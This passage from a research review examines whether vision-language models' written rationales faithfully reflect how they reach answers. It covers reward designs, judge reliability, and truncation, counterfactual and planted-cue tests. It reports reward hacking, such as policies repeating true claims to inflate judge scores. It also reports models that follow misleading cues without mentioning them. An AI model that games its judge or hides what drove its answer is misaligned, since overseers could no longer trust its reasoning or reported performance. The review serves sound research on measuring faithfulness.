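$$R_{\text{add}} = \tfrac{1}{3}R_{\text{acc}} + \tfrac{1}{3}R_{\text{acc}}R_C + \tfrac{1}{3}R_{\text{fmt}}R_G$$

$$R_{\text{mult}} = \tfrac{1}{2}R_{\text{acc}}R_C + \tfrac{1}{2}R_{\text{fmt}}R_G$$

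| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| Additive | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Multiplicative | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Separate normalisation, consistency only | 66.2 | 0.5 |
| Separate normalisation, multipliers fixed at 1 | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| Faithful GRPO | 67.2 | 1.7 |

In the multiplicative version, a correct answer after a contradictory rationale earns no more accuracy reward than a wrong answer. This could explain the lower accuracy, but it makes the remaining 19.6% inconsistency harder to explain.

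The consistency-only version provides the best evidence for separate normalisation, because it beat the additive version on both measures while using fewer rewards. The comparison with the full method is harder to interpret, since neither combined version included the sentence-by-sentence reward. Fixed multipliers already removed nearly all the inconsistency, so adapting them contributed at most about a point of accuracy. The paper gives one figure per method, and Zhao and colleagues found that the random seed alone could shift results noticeably, so the order of the last three rows may not be reliable.

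Kancheti and colleagues conclude that better reasoning leads to better answers. The extra rewards may instead help by giving the model more to learn from. When all five rollouts answer correctly, plain GRPO produces no update from the question, but with the extra rewards, differences in grounding still can.

### Comparing the rationale with a caption

Other designs from 2026 check something other than individual sentences. *PaLMR* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a judge that takes images as input. Before training, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a detailed caption of each image without being told the question. During training, a text-only judge reads the caption and two responses, the new rollout and a reference response from the original model, and picks the better one, with fewer conflicts with the caption as the main criterion. If the rollout loses, its whole reward is zero:

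$$R = S_{\text{vis}}\,(0.9\,S_{\text{ans}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{fmt}})$$

$S_{\text{vis}}$ is 1 if the judge prefers the rollout and 0 otherwise, while $S_{\text{ans}}$ and $S_{\text{fmt}}$ score the answer and the format. The model would now probably lose its reward for answering "yes" because of the man's top hat. But the judge can only catch errors that the caption reveals. If the caption mentions a dark jacket and leaves out the tie, the judge can't check whether "his tie is striped" is true. Geometry problems, where a caption easily misses the exact arrangement of lines, made up a quarter of the questions that the model kept getting wrong in training.

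With about 4,700 training questions, PaLMR reached 70.9% accuracy on HallusionBench, which tests for errors about images, compared with 66.7% for plain GRPO. It also did better on the general benchmark MMMU (59.3% against 57.8%) but slightly worse on MathVista (73.8% against 74.1%). These scores measure only whether the answers are correct. Li and colleagues show examples of better descriptions but don't measure how often the trained model's rationales are true.

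The advantage largely disappeared with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 75.2% on HallusionBench with PaLMR and 75.3% with plain GRPO. The reference responses came from the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Li and colleagues suggest that once the model in training is clearly better than the reference, the comparison no longer separates good rollouts from bad ones. If every rollout beats the reference, $S_{\text{vis}}$ is always 1 and the method reduces to plain GRPO.

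Multiplying the scores worked better here than in Kancheti and colleagues' experiment, but it wasn't clearly the best choice. Giving a bonus of 0.5 for a right answer with a winning rationale produced the same score on MMMU and a slightly higher one on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams.

### Rewarding attention to the right region

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) needs no judge to read the rationale during training. In the warm-up, the model writes a special marker before it reasons, and an extra loss trains the marker's attention. If $s$ is the share of that attention falling on boxes around the relevant parts of the image, the loss is

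$$-0.8\log s - 0.2\log(1-s)$$

which is lowest when $s = 0.8$. Reinforcement learning then compares the model's predictions for each word of a rollout with and without the boxed regions. With the tie hidden, the probability of "tie" in "he is wearing a tie" might fall from 0.9 to 0.1, while that of "wearing" barely moves. Words whose predictions shift strongly count as dependent on the image. A rollout earns an extra reward if its answer is right and those words pay more than twice as much attention to the image as the other words do.

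The attention reward produced the largest gain in average accuracy over seven benchmarks. Accuracy was 47.9% with plain GRPO, 48.6% with an ordinary warm-up, 49.2% with the trained marker, and 51.3% with the attention reward.

The paper also examined whether models use what they describe. For 788 mathematics problems, Gemini 3 Flash listed the key visual facts, then checked whether each response stated them correctly and whether it then used them in its derivation. In one example, another model, Vision-SR1, correctly wrote that an angle was 55° but then calculated with 125°.

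| Model | Facts stated correctly | Of those, facts used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 65.2 | 63.3 | 26.5 |
| Vision-R1 | 70.2 | 54.3 | 41.4 |
| Vision-SR1 | 74.6 | 49.4 | 41.8 |
| Faithful-MR1 | 61.3 | 66.7 | 45.1 |

Vision-SR1 stated the most facts but left half of them unused or changed their values. This is good evidence that rewarding correct description alone can fail to improve how a model derives its answer. The table is weaker evidence that Faithful-MR1 uses more of what is in the image, because the share of all key facts that a response both stated and used (the product of the first two columns) was 40.9% for Faithful-MR1 and 41.3% for the untrained model. Faithful-MR1 differed mostly in stating fewer facts that it didn't use. The untrained model used its stated facts more often than Vision-R1 or Vision-SR1 did but had the lowest accuracy, so how often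 a model uses the facts it states doesn't track accuracy closely.

Rewarding attention also has limits, because a model can attend to the correct region and still write an explanation that conflicts with it. For example, it might attend strongly to the tie and call it a scarf. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), which tests models on differences between pairs of images, includes cases of this kind.

### Checking the examples before training

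It takes less computation to check the warm-up examples once and then reward only the answer. In *Be Faithful When Response*, Gao, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model write rationales divided into short units, such as an observation or an inference, and kept the rationales that reached the right answer. They then removed one unit at a time and had the model answer again. A rationale passed this test if at least one removal made the answer wrong. A judge also scored each rationale from 0 to 2 on use of visual evidence, causal structure, freedom from contradictions and overall quality, and only rationales with perfect scores passed. About 60,000 of 122,000 rationales remained.

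Accuracy averaged over five benchmarks rose from 70.9% to 79.0% after a warm-up on 20,000 of these rationales, and to 79.5% after reinforcement learning. Without the warm-up, reinforcement learning reached only 71.1%, so nearly all the improvement came from the warm-up. But Gao and colleagues didn't compare their selected rationales with the same number of unselected ones, so it isn't clear how much the selection helped. They also didn't measure the quality of the rationales after training, and offer only reward curves as evidence of it. In Kancheti and colleagues' runs, a warmed-up model that was consistent 92.6% of the time became much less so under an answer-only reward, so the reasoning of Gao and colleagues' model might also have worsened during reinforcement learning.

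### How reliable the judges are

All of these methods except Faithful-MR1's attention reward depend heavily on a judge model. Kancheti and colleagues write that they validated their grounding judge against people, but the appendix they cite covers a different judge, which decides whether the final answer is correct. The appendix compares that judge with GPT-5 and contains no human ratings of the grounding judge's sentence-by-sentence verdicts.

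According to the main text, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B supplied the rewards and GPT-5.4 gave the final scores, but an appendix names only GPT-5.4. Scoring with a second model makes it unlikely that the gain in grounding from 72.7% to 86.0% comes purely from errors peculiar to Qwen. Faithful-MR1's evaluation is less independent of its training, because Gemini 3 Flash both drew the boxes used in training and scored the use of visual facts.

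Li and colleagues compared PaLMR's judge with people on 100 responses to geometry questions and found over 88% agreement. The judge has to reason before giving a verdict, which lengthens each training step by 37.5%. Without that reasoning, agreement fell to about 60%, and the trained model's accuracy on MMMU fell to 57.3%, just below plain GRPO.

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to Faithful GRPO's. Model judges and two people labelled each step of 300 rationales as a claim about the image or an inference, then labelled each claim true or false. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 0.93 for separating claims from inferences but only 0.69 for deciding whether the claims were true, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Describing the image first helped slightly, but writing reasons for each verdict did not.

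Newer judges may be better. In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2's judgments matched people's on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions of visual puzzles, and another company's judge matched GPT-5.2 on 97.4%. But spatial questions may be harder to judge. Liu and colleagues, who reward image crops that contain enough information to answer the question, found that GPT-4o's judgments matched people's less often for relations between several objects than for single objects. Faithful GRPO's benchmarks consist largely of questions about such relations.

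When a judge compares whole responses, as in PaLMR, it may also favor the more informative answer even when that answer is wrong. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between pairs of answers about images. Removing the image lowered the models' agreement with human choices by less than five percentage points. The models tended to choose the more informative answer, and GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 percentage points lower when that answer was wrong than when it was right. One model preferred an answer that gave a park's name and said it was written on a bench, although the same model, when asked directly, had correctly said that the photograph didn't show the name.

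PaLMR's judge is given a caption, which should help. But it is also instructed to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, and training with its verdicts produced longer responses than plain GRPO did. Li and colleagues take the extra length as a sign that the model has started to analyse the image first, although rewarding detail would also lengthen responses.

### Learning to please the judge

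Training makes a judge's mistakes more harmful, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case from robot control, in which the reward from a vision-language model rose throughout training but the robot never completed its task.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same problem in VQA. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, and used a larger model to identify responses that exploited the reward. With a reward based on reference answers, the smallest model exploited it 25.5% of the time. Adding a check for words describing visual evidence raised this to 27.7%, and the three larger models also exploited the reward more often. A model could satisfy the check by naming objects, whether or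 not it had used them.

On chart questions, where a vision-language judge replaced the word check, exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual rewards help if the checker is reliable. That is plausible, but the two checkers were used on different tasks. The chart experiment also used the same model as judge in training and evaluation, so a policy that had learned to fool the judge would have appeared to improve.

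A model could exploit Faithful GRPO's score in this way because the score measures the share of claims that are true and ignores how much they contribute. A rationale with one true claim about a jacket and one false claim about a top hat scores 1/2. If the model repeats the jacket claim twice and the judge accepts both repetitions, the score rises to 3/4. The paper gives conflicting rules for repeated claims. Its description of the reward counts them as incorrect, but one part of the judge's prompt treats an accurate restatement as correct and another tells the judge to skip it.

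In one of the paper's sample outputs, the trained model writes four times that there are three giraffes. This repetition may come from the warm-up traces, which zoom in on successively smaller regions, rather than from the reward. But it shows why a second judge isn't a complete safeguard, since the policy can raise its score with both judges by repeating itself if neither penalizes repetition. *VAGEN* (2025), which uses a judge to reward agents' reasoning about what they see, penalizes repetition to limit reward hacking.

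### True sentences that didn't produce the answer

Even a perfect judge could confirm only that the sentences are true. A model could guess "three" from the outline of the group of giraffes, then describe and box each one accurately. Every reward in Faithful GRPO would be high, even though the model didn't get its answer by counting the giraffes. The spatial results are consistent with this possibility, since the untrained model did nearly as well without writing a rationale as Faithful GRPO did with one.

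Faithful-MR1's masking test shows more than a judge can. If hiding the tie makes the word "tie" less likely, that part of the image influenced the rationale. But the test doesn't show what influenced the answer. The model could use the tie to write "he is wearing a tie" and still answer "yes" because of the chandeliers.

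## Changing the rationale to see whether the answer changes

A model that writes "he is wearing a tie" and answers "yes" may have used that sentence to reach its answer, or it may have answered "yes" whatever it wrote. Researchers can test this by altering the sentence and having the model answer again. They compare

$$p(a \mid I, Q, r) \quad \text{and} \quad p(a \mid I, Q, r')$$

where $r$ is the model's own rationale and $r'$ is the altered one. The image, the question and the model stay the same, so any difference comes from the text. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.9 after the tie sentence. If it drops to 0.2 after "he is wearing a T-shirt", the answer depends on the rationale. If it stays at 0.9, this change to the rationale made no difference. The Stop-Think and Wrong-Think tests by Zhao and colleagues follow the same logic.

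### Tests on text alone

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed a set of these tests for text-only language models. They had a 175-billion-parameter model answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions and altered its rationales, which averaged four sentences, in several ways.

Researchers cut a rationale off after each sentence and had the model answer at once. They also had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there. In both tests, an unchanged answer suggests that it was determined before the rationale was complete. They replaced the whole rationale with rows of dots to see whether extra tokens help regardless of what they contain, and paraphrased rationales to check whether the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss.

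The dots didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the rationale made little difference to it, so the benefit of a rationale seems to come from its content. How much the answer depended on that content varied by task. The full rationale changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

How much answers depended on the rationale wasn't closely related to how much the rationale helped. Answers to a set of logic puzzles depended on it more than answers to any other set except the algebra problems, yet writing a rationale raised accuracy on the puzzles by only one point. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a rationale more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a more capable model can often predict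 the answer confidently without the rationale. On addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, answers also depended less on the rationale when the sums were easier.

### Wrong words and wrong crops

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu and colleagues applied this method to models whose rationales contain pictures. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner can zoom in while they reason. Each model writes text and the coordinates of a box, a program enlarges that part of the image and adds the crop to the model's input, and the model continues reasoning. A reader who sees a crop of a tie followed by "yes" will naturally assume that the crop helped the model answer.

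They altered the text by having GPT-4o insert one mistake, such as a wrong colour or position, that matched one of the wrong options. They altered the pictures by replacing each crop with another region that hardly overlapped it. They compared accuracy before and after each change. The table shows the results on V* Bench, a benchmark of questions about small objects in high-resolution images. The table includes a third model, which Liu and colleagues trained with a reward for better crops. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the alteration had no systematic effect.

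| Model | Accuracy before | Change with wrong text | p-value | Change with wrong crops | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 89.0 | −13.1 | 0.0001 | −1.1 | 0.69 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 87.4 | −8.2 | 0.0001 | −1.6 | 0.38 |
| Trained with the crop reward | 91.1 | −17.8 | <0.0001 | −3.7 | 0.016 |

The wrong crops reduced the number of questions that DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner answered correctly by two or three, out of fewer than 200. On two versions of another benchmark, HR-Bench, wrong text lowered these two models' accuracy by 3.2 to 13.3 points, and wrong crops again had no significant effect.

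If an alteration changes 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of the answers have changed. Liu and colleagues therefore counted the two kinds of change separately. For DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, wrong text still changed more answers than wrong crops did.

However, the comparison probably exaggerates the difference between words and pictures. The altered text supports a particular wrong option, while a wrong crop only fails to show the right object, and the model still has the original image. Liu and colleagues also define the effect of the crops with the text held fixed, so the test misses any influence a crop had through the words. If the model looked at a crop and wrote "the scarf is red", that sentence remains after the crop is removed. The results therefore show that these models rarely need the crop once they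 have the text and the full image, but not that the crop never mattered. Liu and colleagues call the analysis a diagnostic probe, not strict causal identification.

### Rewarding crops that are sufficient and small

Liu and colleagues blame the training rewards, which encouraged the models to use crops without checking what the crops showed. They had GPT-4o judge whether each response's crops were relevant and whether they were sufficient. Crops are relevant if they support the answer the model gave, and sufficient if GPT-4o can answer the question correctly using only the crops and their coordinates. On V* Bench, 50.0% of DeepEyes's responses had relevant crops and 59.4% had sufficient ones. For Pixel-Reasoner, the figures were 26.2% and 41.0%. GPT-4o's judgments matched human annotations about 90% of the time.

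Their reward adds a bonus for sufficient crops to the usual rewards for the answer and the format:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{fmt}} + 0.5\, r_s\, r_m, \qquad r_m = \frac{\text{average number of crop tokens in the group}}{\text{number of crop tokens in this rollout}}$$

During training, a judge model that takes less compute tries to answer from the crops alone, and $r_s$ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The factor $r_m$, which is at most 2, is higher for rollouts that use less of the image than the others in their group. Suppose four rollouts zoom in on the man in the tie with crops of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, an average of 250.

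| Crop | Tokens | $r_s$ | $r_m$ | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of his sleeve | 100 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| His collar and tie | 200 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| His upper body | 300 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| The whole image | 400 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

The smallest crop gets no bonus because it doesn't show the tie. Without $r_m$, the last three crops would all get the same bonus. When Liu and colleagues left out $r_m$, the model learned to "zoom in" on the entire image, typically twice. With $r_m$, the crops on V* Bench covered about 4% of the image on average.

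Training with the full reward raised relevance to 61.3% and sufficiency to 75.9%. The same warmed-up model reached only 28.8% sufficiency when the reward covered just the answer and format. Sufficiency was even lower, at 7.9%, with Pixel-Reasoner's reward, which encourages zooming regardless of what the crops contain.

The reward also seems to have made answers more sensitive to the crops, given the 3.7-point drop in the first table, but the evidence is thin. On HR-Bench, the average effect of wrong crops was still not significant. On V* Bench, replacing the crops with random noise lowered the score by 3.1 points and masking the relevant object lowered it by 2.6, but neither drop was significant. Wrong text lowered this model's score by 17.8 points, so it still depended far more on the text than on the crops.

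The reward doesn't measure dependence, since it checks only whether another model could answer from the crop. Under the formula, a rollout can receive the bonus even when its own answer is wrong.

Better crops did not reliably come with better answers. Over all V* Bench questions, accuracy was 91.1% with the new reward and 85.9% for Pixel-Reasoner. On the 4K version of HR-Bench, however, the new model's crops were sufficient more often than DeepEyes's (51.4% against 44.1%), but its accuracy was lower (72.5% against 76.3%). Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between either score and accuracy across all the models and question types they tested, which makes sense if the models often answer from the full image.

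### Rewarding dependence on the text

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) asked whether rewarding a model only for its answer makes it use its rationale. They also used the answer's dependence on the rationale as a reward. They worked with text-only puzzles, but their question applies to VQA too.

Their measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), extends the truncation test. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ tokens of the rationale, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. Then

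$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 before the rationale begins and stays there throughout, CIR is 0. If it starts at 0.2 and reaches 0.9 only near the end, CIR is high.

A second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), checks whether the rationale makes sense by itself. A program deletes the answer from the rationale, and another language model tries to work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient, since a rationale can pass with steps missing.

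Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an answer-only reward on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model's answer was practically fixed before the reasoning began. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

They then trained the model to answer directly, without a rationale. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, direct answering worked about as well as reasoning, and slightly better on average. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned was ahead by 18 points. An answer-only reward therefore seems to teach a model to use its rationale mainly on tasks where the rationale helps. Rationales may not help on many VQA questions, since Zhao and colleagues' models lost little accuracy in the Stop-Think test.

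Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, they first had the model imitate a few rationales from a stronger model. With 64 examples, CIR after reinforcement learning was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without any, and SR rose from under 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy improved as well. The other remedy needs no examples and adds one of the measures to the reward:

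$$R = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

With $\alpha$ or $\beta$ set to 1, training on either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its rationale, but the gain remained when restatements of the question were removed before scoring.

Rewarding CIR has its own weakness, because CIR rises when the answer becomes probable late in the rationale. A rationale that argues for "no" and reverses itself in the last sentence would score well, though it would explain the answer poorly. Yu and colleagues' checks suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale. They found that high-scoring rationales contained more concrete steps and calculations. No comparable experiment has tested these rewards in VQA.

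### Editing the evidence in the image

Changing the text can show that an answer depends on the words "he is wearing a tie", but researchers have to change the image to find out whether the tie itself mattered. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* removes a small object selected by a separate model that is given only the image. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) instead choose what to edit based on the model's own explanation.

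The procedure first asks the model being tested to answer a question about an image and explain its answer. A language model picks out the visual features that the explanation cites, and an image editor changes them. The tested model then answers and explains again. A judge model gives 1 point if the new answer fits the edit and the new explanation reflects it, and 0 otherwise. On 120 questions that require outside knowledge, average scores ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Gemini's score fell to 0.56 when a different language model chose the edits and judged the results. Two of the open models scored about the same with the original judge.

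This version of the test assumed that changing a cited feature should change the output in a predictable way. That is too strict when the feature is only one of several good reasons for the answer. A model might recognise a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, and it should still answer "car" after the headlights are removed. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) therefore accept an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer cites the removed feature. They also check that each edit falls mostly inside the intended region.

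The newer benchmark has 300 questions, including some about driving and spatial relations. Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest of the six models, at 0.60, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. Models updated their answers more often than their explanations. One model identified a racket by its strings, and after the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, it gave the same answer and still mentioned strings. Two people judged 100 of the edits and agreed on 88, and the automatic score matched their shared verdict on 83 of those 88.

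A model may fail this test because it ignored the strings all along, in which case its first explanation was unfaithful. Or it may have used them the first time and then misperceived the unfamiliar object in the edited image, which is a failure of grounding. Ding and colleagues treat a failure as evidence of a gap, but they take a pass to mean only that the test found no inconsistency.

Image editors can also leave artefacts that affect the answer. To check, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* had the editor reproduce 500 images without removing anything. When one model answered before explaining, its answer probabilities shifted by an average of 0.035 for these copies and 0.096 for images with an object removed. Artefacts could thus account for perhaps a third of the latter shift.

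### Comparing what the answer and the explanation draw on

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compare the two sets of contributions. This avoids having to judge edited outputs. Their method, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. It hides many different combinations of words and image patches and records how the probability of the output changes when a given word or patch is present. The average change is that word or patch's contribution, which can be positive or negative.

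With $c_A$ for the list of contributions to the answer and $c_E$ for the list of contributions to the explanation, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{c_A \cdot c_E}{\lVert c_A\rVert\,\lVert c_E\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the two lists are proportional, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite. Suppose the tie contributes 0.1 to a model's answer, the chandeliers 0.6 and the question 0.3, while the tie contributes 0.7 to its explanation, the chandeliers 0 and the question 0.3. The score is 0.31. In principle, the method can therefore detect a model that bases its answer mostly on the chandeliers but cites the tie in its explanation.

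The table gives results for 100 VQA questions and four models with 7 billion parameters each. The first three columns show the image's share of the total contribution.

| Model | Image share, answer | Image share, explanation after answer | Image share, rationale before answer | CC-SHAP, after | CC-SHAP, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 13% | 37% | 39% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 3% | 31% | 29% | −0.07 | −0.09 |
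| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 11% | 16% | 17% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 15% | 17% | 17% | 0.43 | 0.34 |

All four models used the image more for explanations than for answers. The contrast was sharpest in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, where the image contributed almost nothing to the answers but nearly a third of the input to the explanations. This would be expected if the model based its answer on the question and then added details from the image to its explanation. mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four, had the smallest differences and the highest scores.

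Parcalabescu and Frank call this a measure of self-consistency and don't claim that it reveals the model's internal reasoning. The explanation and the answer can draw on the same patches in different ways. For example, the model might take the tie as a sign of formal dress in the explanation and of an office in the answer. A low score doesn't always show inconsistency, because a sentence describing a tie needs visual detail that the word "yes" doesn't. The method is also slow, taking about 25 minutes per question for the LLaVA-NeXT models.

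### Objections to these tests

A row of dots, or an obvious error inserted into a rationale, is unlike anything the model would write. Its answer may change because the input is strange, not because it has lost a reason for the answer. Lanham and colleagues suggest that this is why long rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single set of three dots instead, citing evidence that repeated filler makes measurements less reliable. The paraphrasing test partly answers the objection, since accuracy hardly changed even though paraphrases are not the model's own words either. A rationale that the same model wrote in another rollout would be a more natural substitute than dots, inserted errors or paraphrases.

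It can also be hard to tell whether an answer has changed. Parcalabescu and Frank ran Lanham and colleagues' tests on three of their models. On open-ended VQA, cutting the rationale short, adding mistakes and inserting filler each gave a faithfulness score of 100%, while paraphrasing gave 0%, because almost any alteration changed the wording of the answer and the program counted that as a different answer. In another test, one model placed a horse "on the sidewalk" and then, after an irrelevant phrase was added to the prompt, at a "city intersection", which may or may not mean the same thing. On multiple-choice questions, where this problem doesn't arise, the tests that shortened the rationale, added mistakes or inserted filler gave scores between 22% and 40%.

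An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. Lanham and colleagues let the model keep writing after they inserted a mistake, so it could correct it. Suppose the altered rationale says "he is wearing a T-shirt", and the model continues, "but there is a knot at his collar, so it must be a shirt and tie", and answers "yes". The test would count this as a sign that the model doesn't use its rationale, although the correction may have led to the answer. Reading the continuation helps show whether the model made such a correction. SpaceR never corrected the false statement about the apples and still located them correctly, which is much better evidence that its answer didn't come from the text.

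The hardest objection concerns hidden factors. Lanham and colleagues point out that a rationale that comes before the answer need not have caused it. If the chandeliers lead the model both to write about a tie and to answer "yes", changing the sentence won't change the answer, and the test will correctly show that the sentence wasn't needed. But the chandeliers might instead lead the model to write "he is wearing a tie", and the model might then answer from that sentence. Changing the sentence would then change the answer, so the rationale would pass every test of dependence even though it doesn't mention the chandeliers.

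A changed answer doesn't prove that the original sentence was decisive. The tie sentence and the chandeliers may each have been enough for "yes", and a false statement about a T-shirt may have outweighed the chandeliers. Lanham and colleagues couldn't rule out such cases because they had no independent way to find out how their model reasoned. Researchers need to know what an influence was to catch a rationale that omits it, and the simplest way to know is to introduce the influence themselves.

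## Planting a misleading cue to see whether the rationale reports it

Researchers plant a cue, a detail that points to one answer but has no bearing on which answer is right. For the photograph of the man in a tie, the cue might be the sentence "I think the answer is no". If the model answers "yes" without that sentence and "no" with it, the cue probably changed the answer, and a faithful rationale should mention it. If the rationale is only "his jacket looks casual", it omits the cue's influence.

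Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced this test for text-only models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In some prompts, the user suggested an answer. In others, the prompt began with solved examples in which the first option was always correct. Models such as GPT-3.5 changed their answers to match these cues and wrote rationales that justified the new answers without mentioning the cues.

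Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test on models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. One cue was the sentence "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". They kept only the questions on which the model switched to the suggested option, and used a judge model to check whether the rationale included a statement that the cue had affected the answer. Repeating the professor's opinion didn't count. DeepSeek-R1's rationales included such a statement in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model without the reasoning training. The rate depended heavily on the cue. It was 25% for DeepSeek-R1 when the cue was a black square printed beside an option, and not much above 0% for any model when the user asked "Are you sure?"

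### Cues in the question and in the image

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended the test to VQA. They used 100 questions from CV-Bench that ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. A red box marks one object and a blue box marks the other. Each cue in the text had a rough counterpart in the image.

| Cue in the text | Cue in the image |
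|---|---|
| "Hint: According to me, the answer is (A)" | A hint written on the image |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the two options | Which object is on the left |

For every cue they made two versions of each question, one in which the cue pointed to the right answer and one in which it pointed to the wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between the versions shows how strongly the cue affects the model. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, a model gets 25 right only when the cue helps and 9 right only when it misleads. The accuracy gap is 16 percentage points. To check that such a gap isn't chance, they used McNemar's test, which here gives

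$$\chi^2 = \frac{(25-9)^2}{25+9} \approx 7.5$$

A value this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the cue had no effect. They analysed rationales only for cues that passed this test, and calculated how often the rationales reported the cue from pairs in which the model was right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one.

GPT-4.1 then sorted the rationales into three classes. A rationale *relied* on the cue if it gave the cue as at least part of the reason for the answer. It *discarded* the cue if it mentioned the cue but implied that the answer would have been the same without it. Otherwise the cue was *unmentioned*. Only the first class counts as faithful here, because a rationale that dismisses the cue is also misleading when the cue changed the answer.

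Ordinary models and reasoning models trained by imitation almost never reported the cues, even when the accuracy gap was large. The models trained with reinforcement learning (QVQ, two versions of Gemini 2.5, and o4-mini) reported them far more often. They still reported image cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or which object was on the left. Showing a model 25 solved examples in which the cue always pointed to the right answer didn't make it report the cue more often.

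Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models report a cue when relying on it would sound reasonable. "The hint says A" is at least a reason to choose A, whereas a thick box is no reason to think that a chair is close to the camera. They don't offer a theory of why a model would behave this way.

The comparison between kinds of training is imperfect. The imitation group contains only two models, LLaVA-CoT and VLM-R1, and VLM-R1 may not belong there, because its developers call it "R1-style", a label that normally refers to reinforcement learning. If it belongs in the reinforcement learning group, then reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model reports cues. The rationales also aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI supplies only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, and Balasubramanian and colleagues had to prompt Gemini to include its reasoning in its response.

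### Correct reasoning before a wrong answer

One model was asked whether a refrigerator or a door was closer to the camera. It wrote that the refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than the door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer, without ever mentioning the cue. In another rationale, a model reasoned that a desk couldn't be closer than a pillow, noted that the cue indicated the opposite, and followed it.

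Both rationales reason towards the right answer and then switch to another. Balasubramanian and colleagues found such reversals more often when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, including in models that almost never mentioned cues. They therefore propose using reversals as a warning sign when a rationale doesn't mention what influenced it. But reversals were less common with image cues, which the models were also least likely to report.

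### Cues that were already in the photographs

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested cues already present in the datasets. In the Waterbirds dataset, a model must classify a bird as a water bird or a land bird, and the background may or may not match. LLaVA-CoT was right 95% of the time when the background matched the bird and 36% when it didn't. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model must say whether a person's hair is blond. Blond hair is more common among the women in the set, so a model can use gender as a shortcut.

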